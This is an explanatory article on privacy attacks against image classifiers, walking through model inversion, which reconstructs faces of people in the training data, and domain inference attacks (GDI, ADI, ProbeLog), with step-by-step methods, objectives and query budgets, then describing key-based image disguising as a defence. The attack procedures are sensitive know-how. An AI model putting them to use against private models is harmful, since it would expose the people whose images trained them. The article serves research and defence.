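# Disguising Images and Models to Defend Against Domain Inference and Model Inversion

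## What the attacker wants and what disguising is meant to hide

Image disguising lets the owner of a private image collection train a classifier without exposing the images. The owner, such as a hospital with tissue slides or a firm with staff photographs, transforms every image with a secret key and trains a neural network on the results. People cannot read the transformed images, but the network can still learn to classify them, and it then gives useful answers only for images transformed in the same way. Owners can use disguising to train on a cloud company's computers without letting the company see the data. They can also use it to weaken two attacks on trained models: domain inference, which estimates what kind of data a model learned from, and model inversion, which reconstructs approximate training images.

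### The classifier and what an attacker can reach

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns one label from a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and pick the class with the highest score. The scores, scaled to add up to one, form the confidence vector. For example, a face classifier trained to recognize three employees might compute (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) for a photograph and so pick the second employee. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the confidence vectors for a large set of labelled images give most of the total score to the correct labels.

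An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to calculate gradients, which show how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the confidence in a chosen class. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and read the output, which may be the whole confidence vector or just the top label.

White-box access gives an attacker more than black-box access does, but the gap is smaller than it sounds. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) notes that generative tools can make black-box reconstructions better than the equivalent white-box ones. Withholding confidence scores may not prevent inversion either. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) describes an attack that collects the predicted labels for points spread over a sphere, uses them to estimate the direction of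 the target class's centre, and moves in that direction.

### Model inversion, step by step

The first inversion attacks worked on small tables of facts. In 2014, Fredrikson and co-authors inferred a patient's genetic marker from a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. They tried each possible value of the marker and kept the one that best fit everything else they knew about the patient. Trying every possible value is not feasible for a picture, which has thousands of unknown pixels.

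*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) recovered faces by optimisation instead of enumeration. Starting with only a name and access to the model, the attack searched for the image that gave the classifier's highest confidence in that name. It did this by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raised the confidence. On the simplest of three face classifiers, this took as little as 1.4 seconds. Crowd workers then used the recovered images to try to pick the person out of a line-up. Skilled workers succeeded close to 95% of the time for the simplest model, and less often for the other two.

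This method worked poorly on deeper networks. An image has so many pixels that the optimiser can nearly always find a pattern that scores well but looks like nothing recognisable. According to *The Secret Revealer*, which introduced the generative form of the attack in 2020, earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks had produced nothing convincing. Most later attacks have kept its remedy, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as searching only among images that a suitable generator can produce, rather than among all possible pixel patterns.

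The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from G's output, while G learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. By the end of training, almost any z yields a plausible image of the kind in the training set, such as a face if the GAN was trained on faces.

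The attacker trains the GAN on auxiliary data, meaning images gathered because they resemble the hidden training data. They need not show the same people. Any large set of faces teaches G how eyes, noses and jaws fit together, and the target model supplies the rest. To reconstruct class c, the attacker looks for the latent code

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \big[\, L_{\text{real}}(G(z)) + \lambda \, L_{\text{id}}(f(G(z)), c) \,\big]$$

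and G(z*) is the reconstruction. The realism loss L_real is low when the discriminator scores the image as real. The identity loss L_id is low when the target model assigns the image to class c with high confidence. In its basic form it is the negative logarithm of that confidence, which comes to about 4.6 at a confidence of 0.01 and 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95. The weight λ sets the balance. If it is too small the result is a convincing face of nobody in particular, and if it is too large the search drifts back towards patterns that score well and look wrong. Gu and Chen (2022), in *GAN-based Domain Inference Attack*, use the objective in this form; other authors put the weight on the realism term, which makes no difference to the idea.

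Current attacks wrap this search in two rounds of selection. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set out the stages of PPA, a widely used white-box attack from 2022 that takes a ready-made face generator off the shelf:

1. Draw many random latent codes and keep those whose images already get the highest confidence for the target class.
2. Improve the surviving codes with the target model's gradients, while randomly transforming the images along the way so that the result does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
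3. Transform the finished images at random once more, and keep those whose confidence holds up.

One explanation for why the generator helps so much is geometric. The images that G can make form a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel arrays. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, found that searching through G in effect projects the target model's gradients onto that surface. This removes the off-surface part of the gradient, which is mostly noise.

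The method's main weakness, which matters for everything measured below, is that the optimiser maximises confidence, which is only a proxy for likeness. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CALoR* that very many images satisfy the objective, but only some of them show what the person looks like, while the others fit quirks of the particular network. Real training photographs also don't get a confidence of exactly one, so pushing a reconstruction to that value can make it look less like the true face.

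### How strong inversion is now

The usual measure is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructed images that a second classifier, trained on the same private images, assigns to the intended person. By this measure, attacks have improved quickly. In *Trap-MID* (2024), Liu and Chen ran several generations of white-box attack on the same undefended classifiers, which were trained to recognize 1,000 celebrities from the public CelebA dataset. The 2020 attack scored 14%, *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) scored 56%, and a 2023 attack called PLG-MI scored 96%.

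In work from late 2026, Zhang and colleagues find undefended models about as exposed, with scores between 65% and 96% across two face collections, two network designs and two attacks. Even those figures may come from poorly tuned attacks. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept PPA's generator and the target models fixed, replaced the loss function and raised the step size tenfold. The attack's success rate on an undefended model rose from 82% to 97% for FaceScrub, a collection of 530 people, and from 46% to 70% for CelebA.

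Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, doubted that the reconstructions look like the people they target, because the classifier that scores them has learned the same task from the same data as the attacked model and may make the same mistakes. They collected reconstructions that did not resemble their targets, and a standard scoring classifier still accepted 89% of them as the right person. It accepted under 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers given a random name. They replaced the classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general model that handles both images and text, and asked it whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. When tested on real photographs, Gemini was right about 94% of the time for matching pairs and 96% for non-matching ones.

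In the same experiments, Ho and colleagues also varied the auxiliary data by running several attacks with generators from different sources. The auxiliary images from CelebA show other people from the same collection. FFHQ is a separate set of face photographs, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

| Attack and hidden training data | Auxiliary data | Success, standard classifier | Success, Gemini 2.0 as judge |
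|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI on CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI on CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| LOMMA on CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| LOMMA on CelebA | FFHQ | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| IF-GMI on FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI on FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |

An attacker could train on paintings and sculptures and still recover nearly three quarters of the people in FaceScrub, according to the standard classifier. Under the stricter judge, Gemini, the success rate is only 1.6%. That is below the rate at which Gemini wrongly matches photographs of two different people, so the attacker recovers essentially nobody by this measure. Some of the difference may be due to style, because Gemini's instructions told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hair and glasses but did not mention faces that look painted. The drop from CelebA to FFHQ is harder to explain by style,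 because both consist of photographs. Under the stricter judge, the success rates of PLG-MI and LOMMA each fall by about 25 percentage points, or roughly a third of their successes.

The true success rate stayed below 80% in all the face experiments that Ho and colleagues rescored. With FFHQ as the auxiliary source, PPA recovered between 27% and 47% of the people in FaceScrub, depending on the network. The 97% that Smith and colleagues report comes from the standard kind of classifier, so it probably overstates the true success rate. Their own check supports this. When they scored PPA's original reconstructions from the undefended FaceScrub model with a differently trained classifier, the rate fell from 82% to 46%. The standard classifier can also understate success. For one model trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, the same switch raised the score from 43% to 90%.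 These results suggest that a white-box attacker with good auxiliary faces gets a recognisable likeness for between a quarter and four fifths of the people in an undefended model, which is enough to need a defence.

Evidence from images other than face photographs is more limited. Gu and Chen found that well-chosen auxiliary data changed attack accuracy by up to about 30% on small greyscale images of digits, clothing, faces and objects, although they used the target model to grade the reconstructions. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) studied attackers who invert a network's intermediate signals instead of its confidences, and found that reconstructions of handwritten digits were much worse when the attacker had trained on other handwritten characters. *DiffMI* (2025) is the main counterexample. Its attack uses one fixed image generator,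 and matching that generator's training data to the target brought little benefit. However, it attacks face-recognition systems that handle people they never trained on, so the result may not apply to classifiers with a fixed list of classes.

An attacker needs to know a model's domain, such as whether it classifies faces or tissue slides, to choose good auxiliary data. The attacker uses domain inference to find this out.

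### What disguising changes

Sharma and Chen (2019) describe the general scheme in *Disguised-Nets*. Let T be a transformation that depends on a secret key K, such as a secret rearrangement of an image's blocks. The owner applies T to every training image x, keeps its label y, and trains a network D on the pairs (T(x), y). To classify a new image, the owner disguises it with the same key and computes D(T(x)). The owner can use any standard architecture for D and train it with the usual software and graphics processors, unmodified.

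Sharma and Chen hope that T, because it transforms every image in the same way, preserves enough similarity between images of the same class for a network to detect. They say they have no theoretical justification for this and rely on experiments.

If an attacker runs the inversion search above against D with a generator that makes ordinary faces, D's confidences should carry little information about the people in the training set, because D was trained only on disguised faces. A generator of disguised faces would match D's training data better, but even a perfect attack would then recover only something close to T(x), and the attacker would still have to undo T.

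The protection therefore depends entirely on keeping the key secret, because anyone who can apply T effectively has an ordinary classifier f(x) = D(T(x)), and the inversion attacks apply to it as before.

In Gu and Chen's phrase "data and model disguising", "model disguising" refers only to the effect of training a model on disguised data, which makes the model useless, or nearly so, for inputs without the disguise. It does not involve scrambling the weights of D or encrypting the network.

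### Three attackers

**The cloud provider** stores the disguised training images and trains D, so it has every T(x), the numbered labels and white-box access to the model. Sharma and Chen assume the provider is honest but curious, meaning that it runs the computation correctly but studies any data it handles. Model inversion gains this attacker little, since it could at best approximate disguised images that the provider already stores. The provider's aim is instead to work out what those images show, or to work out K.

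**The outsider** can only send queries and read the answers. Gu and Chen's version of this attacker knows the image size and the number of classes and receives full confidence vectors, but doesn't know what the model is for. Whether disguising hinders the outsider depends largely on where it happens. If the service accepts ordinary images and applies T itself, the outsider is querying D(T(x)) and faces no disguise. If the service accepts only disguised images, an outsider without the key has no suitable images to send.

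**The attacker with known pairs** is either of these two who also has some original images together with their disguised versions. For example, a provider might recognise that the owner had included a public dataset and match some of its pictures to their disguised copies. Sharma and Chen assume the attacker has no such pairs. Gu and Chen warn that, if a disguise multiplies image blocks by secret matrices, an attacker with enough pairs can estimate the transformation by regression, the same method used to fit a line through points on a graph.

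## How an attacker works out what a model is for

An owner could try to keep an attacker from finding good auxiliary data by hiding what the model is for. The interface would accept an image of a fixed size and return a list of numbers, with no class names, documentation or sign of whether the numbers stand for employees or tumours. This would take almost no effort and leave the model's accuracy unchanged. It might also hinder two other kinds of attack that, as Gu and Chen (2023) point out in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack*, start from knowledge of the domain: membership inference, which estimates whether a particular record was in the training set, and property inference, which estimates overall facts about the training data.

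But the model's answers still depend on what it learned. A classifier trained on faces will usually give one person much higher confidence than the rest when shown a face, and spread its confidence more evenly when shown a shoe. An attacker can submit many kinds of image and note which kinds get confident answers.

Domain inference is a concern mainly for private models. A company that sells image recognition to the public normally advertises what the service recognises, so an attacker has nothing to infer. Gu and Chen consider an attacker who has stolen a model file or broken into a private interface.

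### Ranking candidate datasets with a GAN

Gu and Chen's first attack, which they called model domain inference (MDI) and later GDI, compares the model with a list of candidate datasets, one for each domain that the attacker thinks possible. It uses a GAN, as inversion attacks do, but for a different purpose. The attacker takes these steps for every candidate:

1. Train a GAN on the candidate dataset until it produces plausible images of that kind, and save it.
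2. Make a copy of the GAN and continue training it, with the target model now scoring the generator's images alongside the discriminator.
3. Generate one set of images with the saved GAN and another with the copy, and measure the distance between the two sets.

The attacker then ranks the candidates by this distance, smallest first. The top candidate is the one whose GAN the target model disturbed least.

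During the continued training, the generator G adjusts to lower

$$L_{\text{real}}(G(z)) + \lambda \, \big[ -\log \max_c f_c(G(z)) \big]$$

where f_c is the target model's confidence in class c. This is nearly the inversion objective, except that the attacker doesn't name a class: the second term is small whenever the model is sure of any class at all. Gu and Chen settled on a weight λ of 500 by experiment, which gives the target model a strong influence. An image with a top confidence of 0.95 adds a penalty of about 26, and one with a top confidence of 0.20 adds about 800.

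If the candidate dataset resembles the hidden training data, the model already classifies the generator's images with high confidence, so the extra training changes them little. If the candidate dataset contains handwritten digits but the model was trained on faces, the extra training has to change the generator's digits much more to raise the model's confidence, and they become less like the digits that the saved GAN produces.

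GDI compares two sets of generated images, rather than comparing the copy's images with the real candidate images, because GANs imitate some datasets much better than others. If it used the real images, a poor GAN would make its candidate look distant whatever the target model did. Comparing two generated sets removes much of this effect, and Gu and Chen found that it gave better rankings for every dataset they tried. They also tested an attack that skips the continued training. It runs an ordinary inversion with each candidate as auxiliary data and measures how far the reconstructions are from the candidate. This attack ranked the candidates less well than GDI throughout.

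Gu and Chen present GDI as a black-box attack, but the continued training is harder without the model's weights. Training a generator usually requires the gradient of the penalty, which passes through the target model. A thief who has the model file can calculate this gradient. Someone limited to queries would have to estimate it, for example by changing an image slightly and measuring how the model's confidence changes, which takes many queries per image.

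### Measuring the distance between two datasets

GDI needs a number for how far apart two sets of images are. Gu and Chen use the optimal transport dataset distance, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) introduced in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*. Optimal transport treats each dataset as a pile of earth and finds the least work that would reshape one pile into the other:

$$OT(\alpha, \beta) = \min_{\pi} \int c(x, x') \, d\pi(x, x')$$

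Here α and β are the two datasets, c(x, x') measures how much image x must change to become image x', and π is a plan that specifies how much of each image in α goes to each image in β. For example, suppose each dataset has two images. If c is 1 for the two first images and 2 for the two second images, but 5 and 4 for the crossed pairs, the best plan matches first with first and second with second. The distance between the datasets is the average of c under that plan, which is 1.5.

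Labels complicate matters, because there is no obvious distance between the label "seven" in one dataset and the label "ankle boot" in another. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi solved this by replacing each label with the collection of images that carry it. In the notation of *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020), the distance between two labelled images is

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)^p = d(x,x')^p + W_p^p(\alpha_y, \alpha_{y'})$$

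The first term on the right compares the two images. The second is itself an optimal transport distance, between all images labelled y and all images labelled y'. The power p sets how heavily large distances count. The measure does not use the names of the labels, so it works on datasets whose classes have nothing in common.

It also needs no pretrained network. The best-known alternative, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares images using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gu and Chen could not apply that network directly to their greyscale images.

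### How good the rankings are

Gu and Chen score the rankings with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure for search results. Each candidate has a relevance score r, equal to the largest distance in the comparison minus the candidate's own distance from the true training data, so that the closest datasets score highest. For the first m places of a ranking,

$$\text{DCG}_m = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG}_m = \frac{\text{DCG}_m}{\text{DCG}_m \text{ of the ideal ranking}}$$

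where r_i is the relevance of the candidate in place i. A perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose three candidates have relevance 100, 60 and 0, and the attack swaps the first two. It scores 0.60 for the top place alone and about 0.89 for the top two, so a near miss still earns a good deal of credit.

The relevance scores come from the same dataset distance that the attack uses. A high NDCG therefore means that the attacker, without seeing the training data, has roughly recovered the ranking this distance would give if it were computed from that data. It does not measure whether a person would pick the same domain as nearest.

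The experiments used eight public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and Clothing (clothing), LFW and Emotion (faces), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects). Gu and Chen converted the images to greyscale, resized them to 36 by 36 pixels and kept seven classes from each dataset. They then trained a target model on one dataset, using ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, and gave the attacker the other seven datasets as candidates.

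This made the attacker's task easier than it would often be in practice, because every hidden dataset had an obvious match among the candidates, and a real attacker may not have one that close.

GDI did worst on the two CIFAR datasets. The GANs imitated these datasets poorly, which made it hard for the attacker to separate the target model's disturbance from the GAN's own flaws. Gu and Chen used a GAN design from 2017 and trained it on 100 images per class, so the weakness probably has more to do with their generator than with photographs of objects, and model owners shouldn't rely on it.

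To test whether GDI's rankings help an attacker produce better reconstructions, Gu and Chen ran model inversion without auxiliary data and then with the candidates that GDI had ranked first, second and third. Auxiliary data from the top of the ranking raised attack accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points, and higher-ranked candidates helped more.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is hard to interpret. The attacked model itself graded the reconstructions, so the accuracy partly measures how much the search raised that model's confidence. Gu and Chen also compared the three best candidates with no auxiliary data rather than with a badly chosen dataset, so some of the 30 points may come from starting with real pictures of any kind. Ho and colleagues' comparison of photographed and painted auxiliary faces is better evidence that the domain matters.

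### Searching class by class

GDI can only identify which whole dataset is nearest to the hidden training set. If that set shares two classes with one candidate and three with another, neither candidate alone is the right answer. Gu and Chen designed their second attack, adaptive domain inference (ADI), to identify individual classes with fewer queries.

Earlier work on model stealing had used a model's answers to choose the next queries. Knockoff Nets, a 2019 attack by Orekondy and co-authors, trains a copy of a classifier from its answers to images that the attacker collects. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), it works without access to the training data, the architecture or the task. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) describes a version that chooses its queries with a learned policy, supplemented by a hierarchy of coarse and fine labels.

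ADI also uses a hierarchy, which the attacker builds by gathering a large pool of images and arranging it as a tree. Each leaf is a class with sample images, and each higher node is a broader category. "Dog" and "cat" might sit under "animal". In the experiments, Gu and Chen used a simple three-level tree with a root, the datasets below it and the classes of each dataset below that. Every node has a local probability. The probabilities of the nodes under one parent start out equal and always add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities along the path from the root to a leaf gives the chance of reaching that leaf.

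A single query goes as follows:

1. Start at the root and choose branches at random, according to their probabilities, until the walk reaches a class.
2. Draw an image from that class and submit it to the target model.
3. Decide from the confidence vector whether the model recognised the image.
4. Raise the probability of the class if it did and lower it if it didn't, then make a smaller change of the same kind to the node above.

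The third step uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a list of probabilities is spread. For a confidence vector v with m classes, the normalised entropy is

$$H(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} v_c \log (1/v_c)}{\log m}$$

where v_c is the confidence in class c.

Normalised entropy is 0 when the model puts all its confidence in one class and 1 when it gives every class equal confidence. With four classes, it is about 0.12 for the vector (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and about 0.92 for (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Gu and Chen count an image as recognised if the value is at most 0.83, so the first vector would earn its class a reward and the second a penalty.

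They chose 0.83 after trying five thresholds between 0.77 and 0.89 and comparing how well inversion worked with the resulting data. This threshold is lenient enough that, in a model with ten classes, an image passes with a top confidence of only about 0.45 if the other nine classes share the rest equally. The attack only needs the model's confidence to be less evenly spread across the classes than it is for most other images.

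The update adds or subtracts a step δ at the chosen node and spreads the opposite change evenly over its siblings. At level j of a tree with |C| nodes, the step is

$$\delta(j) = \frac{j}{|C|}$$

with the root as level 1. A class at level 3 of a tree with 75 nodes therefore moves by 0.04. If it was one of five equal classes, a reward takes it from 0.20 to 0.24 and each of its four siblings from 0.20 to 0.19.

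The update also changes the probability of choosing each dataset. Suppose the rewarded class belongs to one of seven equally likely datasets. That dataset's probability rises by 2/75, from 0.143 to about 0.170, while each of the other six drops to about 0.138. The overall chance of drawing the rewarded class rises from 0.029 to 0.041. The other classes in its dataset become less likely within that dataset, but their overall chance still rises slightly, from 0.029 to 0.032. So if the model recognises a handwritten "3", the attacker becomes more likely to try other digits next.

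This feedback can reinforce itself, because a branch that gets early rewards gets more visits and so more chances of reward. Gu and Chen therefore added a rebalancing rule. When one node's probability exceeds that of all its siblings combined, the rule moves the excess back to the siblings. Without it, the results were unstable and the search often got stuck on a few branches. A step size ten times larger made the search oscillate, and one ten times smaller made it much slower.

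The attacker sends the images in batches of 1,000 and stops when the average normalised entropy of a batch falls to 0.83 or below. They then sample classes by their final probabilities to get the auxiliary data for model inversion. ADI needs no gradients, so it suits a query-only attacker better than GDI does.

### What the adaptive attack gains and costs

To test ADI, Gu and Chen built five artificial training sets. Each had ten classes drawn at random from seventy, which came from seven of the eight datasets they had used before. For each set, they removed its ten classes from the attacker's pool, left the other sixty, and then trained a ResNet-18 target model.

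The search converged after about 40 rounds in all five cases. The images it selected were closer to the hidden data than GDI's, as measured by optimal transport distance. Gu and Chen then ran the 2015 inversion method of Fredrikson and co-authors, starting from the average of each selection instead of random noise. They again scored the results with the target model, and report that ADI's selections worked 20% better than GDI's.

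The test sets favour ADI, though. Each mixed ten classes from at least five of the seven datasets, with no more than four from any one dataset. GDI can only choose a single dataset, so it could not have done well. Few owners would train one classifier on digits, faces and trousers. A hospital's slides or a firm's staff photographs are much more uniform, and ADI's advantage over GDI would probably be smaller there. The pool also helped the attacker, because it still contained most of the classes closest to each hidden class. If the target was trained on three of the digits, the other seven were still available.

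Query counts matter because the owner of a private interface may notice heavy traffic. In the 2023 preprint, ADI uses 40 to 50 rounds of 1,000 images, or 40,000 to 50,000 queries. For GDI, Gu and Chen count one query for each of about 240,000 candidate images in every pass of GAN training. With 50 to 100 passes, that makes 12 to 24 million queries. They say ADI reduces the number of queries by a factor of 100, which is less than these figures imply.

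GDI does not necessarily need that many queries, however. In the original experiments, each candidate's GAN was trained on only 700 images. If the continued training used the same images, seven candidates would need between 245,000 and 490,000 queries over 50 to 100 passes, plus any queries for estimating gradients. That is roughly five to twelve times as many as ADI before counting the gradient queries. ADI clearly needs fewer queries, but the size of the difference depends on how the attacker runs GDI. Even 40,000 queries would stand out on an internal service that normally handles a few hundred images a day.

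Gu, He and Chen (2025) add a third attack, LDI, in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy*, the conference version of the work. They describe it as a straightforward attack based on hypothesis testing, and Chen (2025) said in a talk that they designed it for comparison with ADI. Hypothesis testing means checking whether some data would be surprising if a default assumption were true. Here, a natural default is that the model does not recognise a given class. The attacker would reject that assumption if the model's answers to a sample of that class were too decisive to be due to chance.

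Gu and colleagues found that ADI converged fastest and needed the fewest queries of the methods they compared. This fits how the attacks work, since a plain test has to use queries on every class in the pool, while ADI soon uses most of its queries on the promising ones.

### Evidence from model search

Chen is an author of all three domain inference attacks and of *Disguised-Nets*, so results from other groups are useful. In *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) studied nearly the same problem for a harmless purpose. They examined the documentation of 1.2 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. Over 30% had no description, and another 28.9% had an empty page or an unfilled template. Someone looking for a model that recognises dogs therefore needs a way to find it by its behaviour.

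The ProbeLog method submits the same 4,000 everyday photographs to every model and records the score that each output gives each photograph. Two outputs that stand for the same thing should score the same photographs highly. ProbeLog compares outputs using only the photographs that the first output scored highest. Using all 4,000 worked far less well, probably because a model's scores for images it doesn't recognise are mostly noise.

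In one test that closely matches an attacker's position, Kahana and colleagues took outputs from 71 real models on Hugging Face and matched each to the nearest output in a library of 1,500 models they had trained on known classes. Although the library covered 1,000 concepts, the nearest output represented the same concept 40.6% of the time, and at least one of the nearest five did 58.6% of the time. An attacker could build a similar library and use it to name a stolen model's outputs one by one. A few correct names would usually be enough to reveal the domain.

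Kahana and colleagues also searched by the name of a concept, such as "dog". They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to predict which photographs an output for that concept should score highly. The top search result was right for 43.8% of the concepts in their own library, where a random choice would be right 0.1% of the time, and for 34.0% in the collection of real models.

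ProbeLog sends about a tenth as many queries as ADI, but it reads the raw scores that a network computes before scaling them into confidences. An attacker with a stolen model file can compute those scores, while one who queries the model through an interface may get only the confidences.

Other work suggests that an attacker can learn more than the domain. *Image Classifiers Leak Sensitive Attributes About Their Classes* (2023) presents Caia, a black-box attack on face classifiers that uses text-to-image generators. It can infer the hair colour, gender and racial appearance of the person a class represents, even though the training labels included none of these. An attacker can therefore still learn a good deal about a person whose name has been replaced with a class number.

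### What the attacker needs

Both GDI and ADI need a pool that includes something close to the hidden domain. Without one, GDI still produces a ranking, so the attacker gets a top candidate and may not realise that it is useless. ADI should instead fail to converge, and Gu and Chen suggest giving up after about 100 rounds. This warning depends on the assumption that models give low-confidence answers to unfamiliar images. If a model gives confident answers to images unlike its training data, ADI would reward the wrong classes and could converge on them.

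The choice of images strongly affects ProbeLog's results. When Kahana and colleagues replaced the everyday photographs with artificial patterns, the success rate for matching real models to their library fell from 40.6% to 1.3%. With photographs from ImageNet, which also supplied the library's training data, it rose to 57.8%. They warn that their everyday photographs include no medical concepts, and that searching for them would probably require more suitable images.

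This gap would help a hospital against a careless attacker, but an attacker who suspects a medical model can add publicly available X-rays and tissue slides to the pool. None of the experiments with GDI, the 2023 version of ADI or ProbeLog included medical images, so it is unknown how well these attacks would distinguish one kind of scan from another.

The attacker also needs confidence vectors. ADI can't compute an entropy from a single label, and GDI's penalty depends on the top confidence. Gu and Chen suggest that an attacker who sees only labels could construct substitute confidences. For example, the attacker could submit many slightly altered copies of an image and count how often each label comes back. At 50 copies per image, ADI's 40,000 queries would become two million. Returning only the top label therefore doesn't rule out the attack, but it forces the attacker to send many more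 queries, which makes the attack easier to notice.

An owner planning for the worst should assume that the attacker already knows the domain, since a cloud provider can often guess it from the customer's name. *Secure-by-Disguise* (2026), an evaluation of image disguising for medical models, makes this assumption even for the weaker of its two attackers, who knows the application domain, the network design and the disguising method but not the key. Disguising doesn't depend on keeping the domain secret, because the attacker's pool of ordinary images, however large, contains nothing that resembles images transformed with a secret key.

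## Disguising each image block with a secret key

Sharma and Chen first presented their disguising method in *Poster: Image Disguising for Privacy-preserving Deep Learning* (2018). Their 2019 preprint described the full method, which multiplies each image block by a matrix. *A Comparative Study of Image Disguising Methods for Confidential Outsourced Learning* (Sharma and colleagues, 2022) included the standard cipher AES as an alternative to the matrices. Chen, Gu and Sharma published the journal version in 2023 under the name DisguisedNets.

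The owner disguises an image in two or three steps:

1. Cut the image into blocks of equal size.
2. Optionally, rearrange the blocks in a secret order.
3. Change the pixel values inside each block, either by multiplying them by a secret random matrix (RMT) or by encrypting them with AES.

Every block position has its own matrix or AES key, and the owner uses the same set for every image. A 256 × 256 pixel image divided into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels has 4,096 positions, so the full key consists of 4,096 matrices or AES keys, plus the secret order if the owner shuffles the blocks.

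### Shuffling the blocks

Shuffling alone can make a picture hard to read, because an eye may end up next to a chin or a patch of wall. But it leaves the inside of each block unchanged, so an attacker can try to reassemble the blocks like a jigsaw puzzle, looking for colours, textures and lines that continue from one to another. Sharma and Chen note that this gets harder as the number of blocks grows, but that small images may not have enough blocks to be safe. They therefore change the pixel values as well as shuffling the blocks.

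Shuffling is optional because it can reduce accuracy, and the main 2019 experiments used it only for handwritten digits. *Secure-by-Disguise* specifies that when a model has to mark where something is, such as a polyp in a colonoscopy image, the owner must rearrange the marked outlines in the training data in the same way as the images.

### Multiplying a block by a secret matrix

A greyscale block is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour block has three such grids. If X is the grid for one block and R is the secret matrix for its position, the basic form of RMT replaces X with RX.

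R is normally an orthogonal matrix, which means that multiplying it by its own transpose gives the identity matrix. Geometrically, an orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a set of points but can't stretch it. The owner draws R from the Haar distribution, which favours no orthogonal matrix over any other. Here is one block of four pixels:

$$RX = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 20 \\ 30 & 40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -18 & -20 \\ 26 & 40 \end{pmatrix}$$

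The top-left value, for example, is 0.6 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −18. Each new value is a weighted sum of the old values in the same column, so it combines more pixels in a larger block.

The columns keep their lengths. The first column goes from (10, 30) to (−18, 26), and its squared length is 1,000 both before (100 + 900) and after (324 + 676). The second goes from (20, 40) to (−20, 40), and its squared length stays at 2,000. The distance between the columns also stays the same, at about 14.1. If the columns are plotted as points on a graph, this R rotates both by about 53 degrees around the origin.

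Two of the new values are negative, so they are not valid grey levels. The owner can store the disguised blocks as decimal numbers, or shift and rescale the values of all images in the same way.

Sharma and Chen also tried random projection matrices, which preserve distances only approximately. They preferred orthogonal matrices, which gave clearly better models for handwritten digits and about equally good models for the other images.

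### Adding noise to hide empty areas

Multiplying a column of zeros by a matrix gives a column of zeros. This is a problem for sparse images such as the MNIST digits, which are white strokes on a black background. If the owner multiplies a whole digit image by a single matrix, the black columns to the left and right of the digit stay black, which reveals the digit's position and width. Cutting the image into blocks doesn't remove the problem, because an entirely black block still comes out black.

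Sharma and Chen's remedy is to add random noise before multiplying. In the notation of *Secure-by-Disguise*, the full transformation is

$$G(X_{ij}) = R_j \, (X_{ij} + \Delta_{ij})$$

where X_ij is the block at position j of image i, R_j is the secret matrix for that position, and Δ_ij is a grid of random numbers. The matrix is the same for every image, but the owner draws new noise for each one, with every value between 0 and a chosen maximum N equally likely. (The 2019 preprint puts the matrix on the right in this formula. The transformation then preserves the lengths of rows instead of columns, but otherwise works the same way.)

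Suppose the first column of a block is (0, 0) and the noise is (5, 10). With the matrix R from the example above, the column becomes (−5, 10) instead of staying at zero. In the next image, the same column gets different noise, so the result is different.

The noise also distorts the distances that the matrix would otherwise preserve. If two images have identical blocks at the same position, the disguised blocks typically differ by about 10 grey levels per pixel when N is 25, and by about 41 when N is 100. Sharma and Chen set N to 100 for the digits, where the contrast between stroke and background is about 255 levels, and to 25 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They say images with few empty areas may not need noise.

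### Why a network can still learn

Because every image gets the same matrix at the same position, RMT without noise preserves distances between images as well as between columns. Suppose a second image has the block X′ where the first has X:

$$X' = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 20 \\ 30 & 38 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RX' = \begin{pmatrix} -16.8 & -18.4 \\ 27.6 & 38.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

X and X′ differ by 2 in two of their four pixels, so the distance between them is √8, or about 2.8. All four values of RX′ differ from those of RX, but the distance is still √8. The same holds at every block position, so any two images are exactly as far apart after the disguise as before. Shuffling doesn't change this, since it rearranges every image's blocks in the same way.

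If the owner used a separate matrix for each image, two nearly identical photographs could end up far apart, and images of the same class would no longer share a pattern at a given position.

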